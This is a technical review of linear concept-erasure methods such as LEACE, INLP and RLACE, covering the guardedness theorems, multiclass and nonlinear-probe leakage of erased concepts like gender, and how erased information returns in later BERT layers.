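A linear classifier with direction a and cut-off t guesses class 1 whenever aᵀx > t. Its accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the share of class 1 above t and the share of class 0 above t. If neither this rule nor its reverse beats ½, the two shares are equal. If this is true for every t, the score aᵀX has the same distribution in both classes. If it is also true for every a, we can use the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that the distributions of aᵀX in all directions together determine the distribution of X. This is because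 they fix the average of exp(i·aᵀX) for every a, and no two different distributions agree on all of these averages. X therefore has the same distribution in both classes, which means it is independent of the class.

Nothing computed from X can then reveal the concept. For a balanced concept and ε close to zero, the binary theorem thus assumes something close to independence of X and Z, which is a much stronger guarantee than the one it proves. Conversely, if an MLP recovers a balanced concept after LEACE, X and Z are not independent, so some cut-off on a linear score must also beat chance, and a two-label linear classifier that uses this cut-off leaks information about the concept. For an unbalanced concept, the same reasoning applies to the average of the two within-class accuracies.

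The nearest published result comes from research on fairness. In *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) sought a representation that would make any prediction model built on it fair, without knowing the model in advance. They compared the average of σ(θᵀx + μ) in two groups, where σ is a logistic function. They proved that if the averages are equal for every choice of θ and μ, the groups have identical distributions, so every model built on the representation gives both groups the same average prediction. A very steep logistic function is nearly a cut-off, which connects their result to the argument above.

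LEACE makes the average of θᵀx + μ the same in each class, while Kim and colleagues require the average of σ(θᵀx + μ) to be the same. The logistic function σ is therefore the only difference between the condition for equal means and the condition for independence. For example, if x is 0 in class 0 and is 2 or −2 equally often in class 1, the score x − 1 averages −1 in both classes. But a logistic classifier with this score assigns a probability of 27% to points in class 0 and an average probability of 39% to points in class 1.

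*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) applies a version of the same idea to a single score. Equal selection rates at one threshold do not imply equal rates at another, so the paper proposes making the score independent of the protected attribute, a condition it calls strong demographic parity. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, every linear score satisfies strong demographic parity if and only if the entire representation is independent of the protected attribute.

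However, the argument works only if the premise holds exactly. Suppose that a vector has 768 entries, as in BERT, each 1 or −1 at random, and that the concept is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Flipping any entry flips the concept, so a linear rule can beat chance only on vectors so close to its boundary that one flip changes its answer. The best linear cut-off is right about 51.4% of the time, so the bound from the previous subsection limits the difference in selection rates to less than three percentage points for any two-label linear classifier. But a linear classifier with enough labels can recover the concept completely.

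### More than two labels

Consider again the data with x = 0 in class 0 and x = ±2 in class 1. Suppose the downstream task has three labels, one for each value of x, and the classifier uses the scores −2x − 2, 0 and 2x − 2.

| x | Concept class | First score | Second score | Third score | Predicted task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −6 | First |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | Second |
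| 2 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 2 | Third |

The classifier is always correct on its own task, and its output always reveals the concept, because only members of class 0 receive the second label. Yet the three scores average −2, 0 and −2 in both concept classes. Each score is a linear function of x, so the scores guard the concept as well as x does. The concept leaks when the classifier chooses the highest score. With two labels, this choice is a single cut-off, which can isolate one of the outer points but not both. A third label adds a second cut-off, which isolates the other outer point.

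The predicted probabilities also leak the concept, since the softmax gives the second label a probability of 79% when x = 0 and 12% when x = ±2. *LEACE* acknowledges in a footnote that a second classifier stacked on softmax probabilities can recover a removed concept, and adds that this setup is no longer linear.

In this example the task label determines the concept, so any accurate classifier must reveal the concept, with or without erasure. But someone who relied on the guarantee would not have expected an accurate classifier to be possible. On these data, logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess when predicting the concept itself, yet it can perfectly predict a three-way label that determines the concept, even though the class means are equal.

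Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the problem with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. Let the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one concept class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other, all equally common, so that both class means are at the origin. A four-label classifier with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1) identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept class. At (1, 1) its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so it gives the correct quadrant a probability of 78% when α = 1 and 99.5% when α = 3. Three labels would be enough, because the sum of the two coordinates is ±2 in one class and 0 in the other, as in the earlier example.

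Their general theorem works in the same way. Take several hyperplanes θ₁ᵀx = 0, θ₂ᵀx = 0 and so on, which cut the space into regions, and suppose that all vectors in the same region have the same concept value. Give every region its own task label, and let the score of label j be

α · Σₖ sⱼₖ θₖᵀx,

where sⱼₖ is 1 or −1 according to the sign of θₖᵀx in region j. If x lies in region j, every term of the sum is positive, and the score is α times the sum of all the |θₖᵀx|. Any other label has at least one sign wrong, and each wrong sign lowers its score by 2α|θₖᵀx|. The correct region therefore always has the highest score, and its softmax probability approaches 1 as α grows. A second log-linear model needs only to assign the right concept value to each region. Its V-information about Z comes as close to 1 bit as one likes, which is all there is to know about a balanced binary concept.

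The three-label classifier in the table is an instance of this construction. Appending a constant 1 to the representation, giving (x, 1), allows the hyperplanes to lie at x = −1 and x = 1. With α = 1, the construction gives the scores −2x, 2 and 2x. Subtracting 2 from each gives the scores in the table.

The theorem's statement differs from its proof in two ways. Ravfogel and colleagues use K for both the number of hyperplanes and the number of labels, but the proof uses one label per region, and two lines can make four regions. They also state the condition for the original distribution, while the proof requires it to hold after erasure. This second difference matters because an eraser that sends every vector to the same point guards every concept, and no classifier can recover anything from its output.

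Overlapping classes don't satisfy the condition that each region contains only one concept value, but partial recovery doesn't require it. In the skewed example, the values −9, −1, 1 and 9 alternate between the classes, so the best two-label classifier reveals the concept with 90% accuracy, the best three-label classifier with 95%, and a four-label classifier with 100%. For the vectors of 768 random signs, a classifier with 769 labels can give each possible number of 1s its own label, which reveals whether the number is even or odd.

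With enough labels, a linear classifier can approximate any decision rule. If the score of label j is cⱼᵀx − ‖cⱼ‖²/2 for any K chosen points c₁, …, c_K, the highest score belongs to the point nearest to x. Each label then covers the neighbourhood of one point, and as the number of points grows, these neighbourhoods can together approximate a boundary of any shape. A downstream linear classifier can therefore reveal almost as much about the concept as the most powerful nonlinear probe. This applies to language models because their final layer scores tens of thousands of tokens. *Amnesic Probing* relied on this layer being linear, but selecting the highest-scoring token is a nonlinear step, even though the scores themselves are linear.

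### Tests on the biographies

The proofs show which leaks are possible, but not whether real representations allow them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this for gender, using the biography dataset from De-Arteaga and colleagues. They used the same kind of BERT vectors as *Null It Out*, reduced to 256 dimensions with principal component analysis. They trained on 255,710 biographies and kept 98,344 for testing.

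Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender with relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which trains an orthogonal projection against a log-linear predictor of gender to make the predictor fail. After erasure, new log-linear models predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the majority class. RLACE guards against ordinary log-linear models, but the binary theorem concerns discretized ones, so they trained their models in the usual way and then applied the rounding, for a range of values of δ.

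They compared the V-information about gender in three settings. The amount in the original vectors served as an upper limit. The second measurement used the predictions of an ordinary occupation classifier trained on the erased vectors. For the third, they replaced the occupation classifier with one trained only to leak gender. They joined two log-linear models into a small network, trained it end to end to predict gender, and then forced the inner model to output a single label, which doesn't correspond to an occupation.

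The two-label tests used 15 random pairs of occupations, such as physician and nurse or journalist and surgeon. On average over the pairs, the occupation classifiers leaked far less gender information than the original vectors contained. Classifiers trained to leak gender revealed more than the occupation classifiers did, but still less than a model could recover from the original vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to RLACE, whose projection does not generalise perfectly to new data. The inner model may also have contributed. In the two-label case it was a single logistic unit, which can learn a sharp cut-off. With x = 0 in one class and ±2 in the other, a network of this form would extract 0.31 bits even though the class means are exactly equal. Some of the measured leak could therefore arise because guarding against ordinary log-linear models does not guarantee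 protection against cut-offs. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Repeating it with LEACE and measuring the leak on the fitting data, where the class means match exactly, could do so.

The protection disappeared with more labels. Ravfogel and colleagues trained inner models with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 labels for 25,000 batches of 2,048 biographies, or about 200 passes through the training set. Between 4 and 8 labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. Although the representation had appeared guarded against log-linear models, a few linear boundaries divided it into regions, nearly all of which contained only one gender.

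This is strong evidence that leaking classifiers exist, but weaker evidence about the classifiers people use. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with a softmax layer in the middle, which is a nonlinear probe with a narrow bottleneck, on gender labels. For the multiclass case, they report results only for these adversarial labels, not for a classifier that predicts all 28 occupations. Training an ordinary occupation classifier favors boundaries that reveal gender only to the extent that gender helps predict occupation. How much such a classifier leaks is an empirical question, and also depends on whether someone retrains the final layer after erasure.

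### What later work made of the results

Other papers use the definition of guardedness more than the theorems. *LEACE* points out that, for log loss, guardedness in its sense means ε-guardedness in the sense of Ravfogel and colleagues for every positive ε. *Representation Surgery* (2024) and *MidSteer* (2026) build on the same definition to steer models by pushing their representations towards a chosen class instead of removing it. Both rely on the link between guardedness and class means or covariances, so their guarantees are also about averages.

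Data with equal class means already satisfy any method that requires only equal class means. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* presents a method that keeps more of the information a downstream task needs while still guaranteeing linear guardedness. This makes the task classifier more useful, but the examples with equal means show that the guarantee still does not cover the classifier's decisions.

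Some researchers now measure indirect leaks separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) cites the result of Ravfogel and colleagues as a reason not to rely on a linear probe alone. It adds an MLP probe and two linear probes, each trained on the examples with one task label. It claims better task performance at the same level of linear leakage, but not complete removal of the concept.

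He and colleagues changed the question instead. If a recipient is supposed to learn the task label, they argue, then whatever the label itself gives away about the concept is a cost of the task, and an eraser should prevent only what goes beyond it. For a binary task and a binary concept, they show that a person who knows only the task label can reach an AUROC of

½ + |β|/2,

where β is again the difference in the share of positive task labels between the two concept classes. In their chest X-rays, β is about 0.77, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of about 0.885 for detecting tubes. They prove that if the representation is independent of the concept among examples with the same task label, no predictor of any kind can exceed this ceiling, even if it also sees the label. An attacker who does exceed it has therefore found a leak beyond the task, but one who stays below it has not shown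 that there is none.

This protection covers nonlinear predictors, unlike the binary theorem, and doesn't force the task classifier to make errors. But it requires independence within each task label, and the eraser that He and colleagues derive equalises only the class means within each label. Suppose that, among people with the same diagnosis, one concept class always had the value 0 and the other had −2 or 2 equally often. The eraser would leave these values unchanged, and a cut-off at 1 would still identify the concept class correctly 75% of the time if the classes were equally common.

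## Experiments with nonlinear probes on erased representations

When class means are equal, a nonlinear probe may or may not recover the concept. To test this, researchers fit a linear eraser, apply it to a set of vectors, and train a new nonlinear classifier to predict the concept from the erased vectors. In most of the published tests below, the classifier is much more accurate than always guessing the most common class. It fails in a few tests, and at least some of these failures are due to the probe rather than a lack of information in the vectors.

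### Word embeddings

*Null It Out* reports an early test on GloVe, which represents each word as a 300-entry vector. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each one lies along the line from "she" to "he". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased, and kept 30% of the words for testing. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance accuracy (50%), an MLP with one hidden layer still separated the two classes with 85.0% accuracy.

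The labels in this test come from a linear score, so the original vectors are linearly separable. Once INLP has removed the direction from "she" to "he", a probe must infer a word's old position along it from the rest of the vector. The word's neighbours probably help. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correlation between a profession's gender bias and the bias of its 100 nearest words was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after, so similarly biased words still lay close together. In BERT's word vectors, *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) lists "captain", "politician" and "engineer" among the most male-biased words and "lipstick", "skirts" and "pink" among the most female-biased. If such words form many small groups by topic, a probe can learn which groups are male and which are female, even though the two classes have the same overall mean.

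Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, repeated the test with RLACE. They used the same words except the neutral ones, leaving 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing, and ran the eraser five times from random starting points. Removing a single direction reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to almost 50%. An MLP with 128 hidden units still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy, as did a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classifies a vector by its similarity to the training examples. With 4,500 test words, chance variation is below one percentage point, too small to explain these results. The paper repeats the advice of *Null It Out* to pass erased vectors only to linear classifiers, though the multiclass results in the previous section show that this is not always enough.

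Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, tested a third method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). It computes the covariance matrix between vectors and labels, uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that covary most with the labels, and projects them out. On 15,000 gendered GloVe words, removing one direction left a linear SVM at 100% accuracy, and removing two cut it to 50.2%. By the equal-means theorem, removing one direction should have been enough. A possible reason is that the data were not centred. The first direction can then be the overall mean of the vectors, and only the second is the difference between the classes.

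Before erasure, SVMs with quadratic and RBF kernels predicted gender with 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy, respectively. Both could still predict it after SAL removed 30 directions. But removing 30 is barely a stricter test than removing two. With two labels, the covariance matrix has rank at most two, so the other 28 directions have no covariance with gender and the decomposition picks them arbitrarily.

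| Eraser | Amount removed | Linear probe before | Linear probe after | MLP after | RBF SVM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 35 rounds | 100% | 49.3% | 85.0% | Chance |
| RLACE | One direction or more | 100% | About 50% | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| SAL | Two directions | 100% | 50.2% | – | Above chance |

### Why the RBF results differ

The RBF SVM found nothing after INLP, although an MLP reached 85.0% on the same vectors. The formula for such a classifier suggests how this can happen. It gives a new vector x the score

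f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where xᵢ is a training vector and yᵢ is 1 or −1 according to its class. Training sets the weights αᵢ, subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and the user chooses γ. If γ is very large, a new vector has almost no similarity to any training vector, so f(x) is close to b and every new word gets the same label.

If γ is very small, the exponential is approximately

1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖xᵢ‖² + 2γxᵢᵀx.

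The first two terms vanish from the sum because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. The third contributes a constant, and the last is linear in x. The classifier is then nearly linear, so linear erasure prevents it from recovering the concept. The probe tests for nonlinear information only when γ is between these extremes.

A poor choice of γ could therefore explain the failure after INLP, and the size of the edit could also have contributed. Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP with three classes (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), so each round could delete up to three directions, for a total of up to 105 out of 300. RLACE needs to delete only one direction, which leaves the distances between words almost unchanged.

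### Language models and image encoders

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while a language model's vectors depend on the whole text. Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models, providing the most direct evidence on how linear erasure works on such vectors. After LEACE, their MLPs still beat the majority guess on held-out data by 13 to 22 percentage points on average, depending on the concept. These margins are smaller than on GloVe. The MLPs had about as many training examples as in the RLACE test, but the vectors had at least 896 entries instead of 300, which makes a nonlinear rule harder to learn.

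He and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test of LEACE on images. They used four image models to turn photographs of faces into 768-entry vectors, and chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. They measured recovery by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe after LEACE | AUROC for the erased attribute |
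|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the eraser's own data | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The ranges cover the four image models, with each model's result averaged over the 85 pairs. He and colleagues also gave attackers the task label and measured how well the attackers detected the erased attribute among faces with the same label. After LEACE, the attackers retained between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance.

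LEACE removed more on the chest X-rays. Among images with the same diagnosis, the AUROC for detecting a chest tube fell from 0.822 to 0.606 for logistic regression, and from 0.870 to 0.771 for the better of logistic regression and an MLP. For the diagnosis of collapsed lungs, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but an MLP's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE made both the tube and the diagnosis much harder for linear models to detect, but left most of the information available to an MLP.

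### Evidence from linear probes and cluster plots

Several papers that apply linear erasers evaluate them with linear probes, which cannot detect information that remains in nonlinear form. The main experiment in *LEACE* on recovering gender from BERT representations of biographies used logistic regression. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests LEACE and INLP on language models with new linear probes, and describes the result as reduced linear accessibility rather than an absence of information.

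*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that RLACE reduced the AUROC for detecting whether an answer is correct from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51 in five language models. Because RLACE trains against linear predictors, a linear detector would drop to chance whether or not an MLP could still recover correctness. INLP did not achieve even linear protection here, since the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

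Some studies of text and speech show clusters disappearing after linear erasure. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove a document's language or source from text embeddings. German and French summaries of Swiss court cases formed separate clusters before LEACE and overlapped afterward. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) linearly removes speaker identity from the representations of WavLM, a speech model. It reports that speakers were identified less accurately and that the clusters for individual speakers disappeared from a two-dimensional map.

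INLP also removed the gender clusters from GloVe. When Ravfogel and colleagues automatically divided the vectors into two clusters, agreement between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. On a two-dimensional map, it fell from 83.88% to 0.44%. The MLP still classified 85.0% of the test words correctly. Overlapping clusters are therefore poor evidence that a nonlinear probe would fail. The drop in speaker accuracy is better evidence only to the extent that the classifier was strong and nonlinear.

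*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) argues that the nonlinear information left after linear erasure can be negligible. It scrubs syntactic concepts from a small network for translation and semantic parsing, and checks the removal with a linear probe. It concludes from the network's performance afterwards that most of the syntactic information the network used was linear. The performance is reasonable evidence about what this network used, but an MLP might still be able to recover the syntax.

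### Designing a credible test

Testing whether a concept has been erased requires a newly trained probe, because an eraser may have learned to defeat only the probe it was trained against. As a comparison for RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict occupations while preventing an adversary from predicting gender. The adversary's final accuracy was below 55%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the majority gender, which researchers often take as a sign of successful erasure. New classifiers then predicted gender from the same representations with more than 99% accuracy.

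The eraser, the probe and the final test should also each use separate data. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit LEACE scores 0.5 by construction, and one trained on those data would miss any linear signal that LEACE leaves in new data. In each of five rounds, He and colleagues set aside a fifth of the people for testing, fitted the eraser on most of the others and trained the probes on the rest. They kept all photographs of each person in the same set, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a face.

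A linear probe run on the same split measures how far the eraser failed to generalise. On the faces, its AUROC was up to 0.554. An MLP AUROC of 0.56 would have been weak evidence of nonlinear information, since the MLP might have found the same leftover linear information. The MLP AUROCs were 0.863 or more, which is too far above the linear probe's for that explanation.

Larger probes don't always recover more. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tests methods that hide an attribute in transmitted images, first with a small probe and then with a wider and deeper one trained for ten times as many epochs. With the small probe, two methods had the same leakage, 0.552. With the larger probe, one rose to 0.571 and the other fell to 0.535, although the encoders had not changed. The paper attributes part of the fall to choosing the learning rate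 by accuracy on the probe's training data, which can favour overfitting. Choosing it on a separate validation set avoids this problem.

The results also depend on the type of probe. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares probes for spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. On vectors that record only which words a caption contains, logistic regression scored 0.359 on the study's measure and an MLP scored 0.218. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) searches for the strongest MLP, then probes the erased vectors again with a different MLP, an RBF SVM at seven settings, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The probe that recovered the most among these three varied by dataset.

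Choosing the strongest probe requires enough validation data. In the X-ray study, some validation sets contained one to nine images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so He and colleagues had to choose between logistic regression and the MLP based on performance on all images. In some folds, this favoured logistic regression. For two of the three image models, the reported AUROCs within a diagnosis therefore understate the leak. They were 0.671 and 0.648, while the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

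Because training depends on its random start, He and colleagues averaged each MLP's results over three starts. They also repeated the attack with shuffled concept labels to measure how far the AUROC strays from 0.5 by chance. This margin was 0.023 for the faces and 0.078 for the X-rays, where the rare group was small. An AUROC of 0.55 would therefore have counted as recovery for the faces but not for the X-rays.

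### Control labels

A probe can score well even on held-out data without the representation containing the concept in any interesting sense. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced random labels to detect this. In their part-of-speech test, each distinct word kept the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe that can recognise words could learn the tags and apply them to new sentences. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

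Linear probes were more selective on this task. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other grammatically, MLPs were more accurate, and changes to their design made them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to constrain an MLP, but it often did not make the probes more selective.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLPs to read the answers to simple tasks from six language models and tested them on new inputs. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right answer was among the MLP's top ten words 82% to 88% of the time. With control labels the figure was 88% to 99%, so the MLPs' accuracy was not evidence that the models represented the colours. The scores were presumably high because ten guesses cover most common colours.

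An erasure test needs control labels of this kind when the same examples appear in both training and test data. Each GloVe word has only one vector, so the test words are all new to the probe. A probe that memorised random labels for the training words would score at chance on the test words, so the held-out split already serves as the control. In the part-of-speech test, the same words occur in training and test sentences, so an MLP that recovers the tags after erasure may only have recognised the words. That difference matters to a researcher who wants to know how the network represents grammar, but not to an attacker.

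*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. One probe in the paper predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random tag, so high accuracy on random tags may come from a rich representation rather than from a probe that memorises.

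A different control suits concepts that correlate with another variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states help it answer correctly when another run reuses them. Early states help more often, so a probe might learn only a state's position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

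The same idea would work for the biographies. Shuffling the gender labels among people with the same occupation keeps each occupation's share of women the same. A probe that predicts gender only from occupation would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so any advantage on the real labels would have to come from differences between men and women within occupations. Ordinary control labels are assigned without regard to occupation, so they could not separate those differences from the effect of occupation.

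### Failed probes and missing information

If a probe beats the majority guess on new examples, its margin is a lower bound on the margin the best possible probe could achieve. A probe that fails to beat the majority guess gives only a bound of zero, which holds for every representation, so its failure does not show that the concept is gone. The RBF SVM after INLP and the first MLP that Avitan and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-12B both missed gender information that another MLP found.

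A probe may be able to represent the right rule but not learn it. For the vectors of 768 random signs in the previous section, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of about 768 units can compute exactly whether the number of 1s is even. But gradient descent is very unlikely to find this rule, because any small set of the signs is uncorrelated with the answer. An MLP's failure on these vectors would therefore look the same as its failure on vectors that contained no information about the answer.

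Trying more kinds of probe recovers some of the missing answers, but not all of them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, adding a vector to the model's internal state made the model perform the task, although reading that state through the model's own output layer did not reveal the answer. An MLP recovered the answer in five of these cases, but every decoder failed in the other five. In those five, the answers might have been present in a form that none of the decoders could learn, or the model might have computed them only in later layers.

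A probe's failure to recover an erased concept is still worth reporting. If tuned probes of several kinds all stay near the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, even with plenty of data, an attacker with similar methods and data will probably fail too. A report of such a failure should state which probes were used, how much data they had and how precise the test was. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, for example, used 120 examples per fold to fit the eraser, 40 to train the probe and 40 for testing. A nonlinear probe would learn little from 40 examples, and even if the five folds together give 200 test predictions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points.

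### Successful probes and use by the network

When an MLP recovers gender after erasure, the vectors still contain information about gender, but the network that produced them does not necessarily use it. The probe was trained to predict gender, while the network's later layers were trained for its original task. For example, GloVe is just a table of vectors, with no later layers to use the information, but an MLP can still recover gender from them after every linear eraser that Ravfogel and colleagues tried.

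A direction that a linear probe can easily decode can have a different role from the one its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a language model with 160 million parameters at a stage of training when it did worse than chance at choosing between names. One hypothesis was that the errors came from a direction in the model's internal state that marked whether a name had occurred before. A linear probe could decode this direction. Removing it should have raised accuracy if it caused the errors. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when the direction was removed once, and to 23.0% when four times as much was subtracted, so the direction was not the cause.

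A probe trained on the erased vectors therefore cannot show whether the network itself recovers the concept. Testing this requires passing the vectors through the network's later layers, with their weights unchanged, and measuring the output.

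## Experiments on later layers of a fixed network

To find out whether a network's later layers bring an erased concept back, researchers run the network up to a chosen layer, erase the concept there, and let the remaining layers compute with unchanged weights. They then train a linear probe on the output of each later layer. If a probe beats the majority guess, the network's own computation has made the concept linearly readable again. (Layers that continue training after the erasure can also adapt to it, which makes for a different experiment.)

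### Two routes of return

BERT and most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer keeps a separate vector for each token and updates it by addition. Leaving normalisation aside, the vector hᵢ at position i becomes

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ,

where aᵢ is the output of attention and mᵢ is the output of an MLP. Attention takes weighted averages of linearly transformed vectors from position i and from other positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. If the classes have equal means in hᵢ, any gap between their means in h′ᵢ must come from aᵢ or mᵢ.

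Because the MLP is nonlinear, it can turn information that survives at position i in another form, such as a difference in spread, into a difference in means, as in the earlier ReLU example.

Attention can also recover a concept that has been erased at every position, and it does not need a nonlinear step. Suppose each token's vector has two entries, one for whether the word is a noun and one for whether the next word is a noun, and that the two properties are independent. Erasing each word's own tag makes the first entry constant but leaves the second unchanged, because the second has no covariance with that tag. An attention head can then restore each word's tag by copying the second entry from the preceding position. In real text, neighbouring tags are correlated, so LEACE would also subtract from the second entry whatever the word's own tag predicts about the next one, but the rest would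 remain.

An MLP that receives only hᵢ cannot increase the mutual information between the label and the vector at position i, but attention can because it reads from other positions. By the data-processing inequality, neither can increase the mutual information between the label and the vectors at all positions taken together.

### Designs that separate the routes

Blocking attention is one way to isolate the nonlinear route. After the erasure, the experimenter replaces the attention outputs at position i with their average over many texts, so that no information specific to the sentence arrives from other positions. If the concept still returns, the MLPs have recovered it from the position's own vector. However, the edit is severe, so if the concept does not return, the reason might only be that the edit disrupted the network.

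A less disruptive design varies which tokens the eraser changes. If less of the concept returns when the experimenter also erases it at other positions, attention was probably carrying it from there. The experimenter can also train a strong nonlinear probe on the erased vector at position i. If that probe cannot recover the concept but a linear probe can two layers later, attention is the more likely source, although the nonlinear probe may have missed something.

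BERT learned to predict words replaced with a mask token. The vector at a masked position starts with no information about the missing word, so anything a probe finds there about the word in later layers must have come from the context through attention.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used masked verbs to track how grammatical number passes from one token to another in BERT. When "goes" is masked in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires information that "boy" is singular. They used INLP to erase number from nouns, verbs or masked verbs at different layers, then measured the effect on later layers and on the choice of verb. Number passed from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8 of 12, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. Erasing it only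 at the noun and the verb would therefore leave copies in the words around them.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses separate subspaces for the grammatical number of nouns and verbs. An eraser fitted on nouns could therefore leave a verb's number in place, even if applied to every token.

### Part of speech in BERT, layer by layer

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether an erased concept returns in later layers. They fitted INLP to the vectors at one layer, stopping when a linear classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class. They then applied the projection, continued the forward pass and trained a linear probe on each later layer. The concepts were part of speech (12 classes), named entities (such as people and places), and the starts and ends of phrases. The study left out finer part-of-speech tags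 and syntactic dependencies because erasing them would have required deleting too many dimensions.

They projected the words in each sentence but not BERT's special tokens, such as the start and end markers. Later layers could therefore recover the concept by either route, and attention could draw on the unedited special tokens.

When the words were visible to BERT, most of the linearly readable information about part of speech came back after an early erasure. If INLP had removed it at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points lower than in the unedited network. Probes on the unedited network were more than 80% accurate at every layer, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. After erasure in the upper layers, accuracy was 16.57 to 46.39 points lower than in the unedited network.

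A plausible explanation is that the early vectors still identified the word. A later MLP can compute a word's usual part of speech from its identity, and erasing earlier leaves more layers that can do this. Attention could have produced the same result by bringing in grammatical context, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Masked words showed the opposite pattern, with part of speech much harder to recover after erasure in the lower layers than in the upper ones. When INLP removed it at layer 2, probes on the remaining layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1%. Perhaps the representation of a masked position contains no information about the word's identity at layer 2 but already encodes a prediction of the missing word by the upper layers. Elazar and colleagues found no consistent trend across the four concepts and left the question open.

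They also measured how erasing a concept at each layer affected BERT's word predictions, this time comparing the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. For masked words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, it mattered most at layer 11, where INLP reduced accuracy by about 41 points. In some earlier layers, erasing a concept improved the predictions.

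These results fit the recovery results. Erasing part of speech does little harm where later layers can rebuild it, and more harm where they cannot or where few layers remain. A small effect from erasing a concept at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not need the concept there.

### The choice of eraser and control

INLP makes these experiments harder to interpret because it deletes about a third of BERT's dimensions, even for the 12 part-of-speech classes. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the final-layer experiment on visible words, for which BERT's accuracy was 94.12% before any edit.

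| Concept | Eraser | Projections | Word prediction after erasure | After the same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Syntactic dependency | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
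| Syntactic dependency | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

For two of the three concepts, random projections damaged word prediction more than INLP did, so the INLP results for those concepts are no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE did more damage than its random control in every case. Its effect on word prediction was much smaller than INLP's, but not because the concept remained linearly readable, since LEACE brought linear probes close to or below the accuracy of guessing the majority class.

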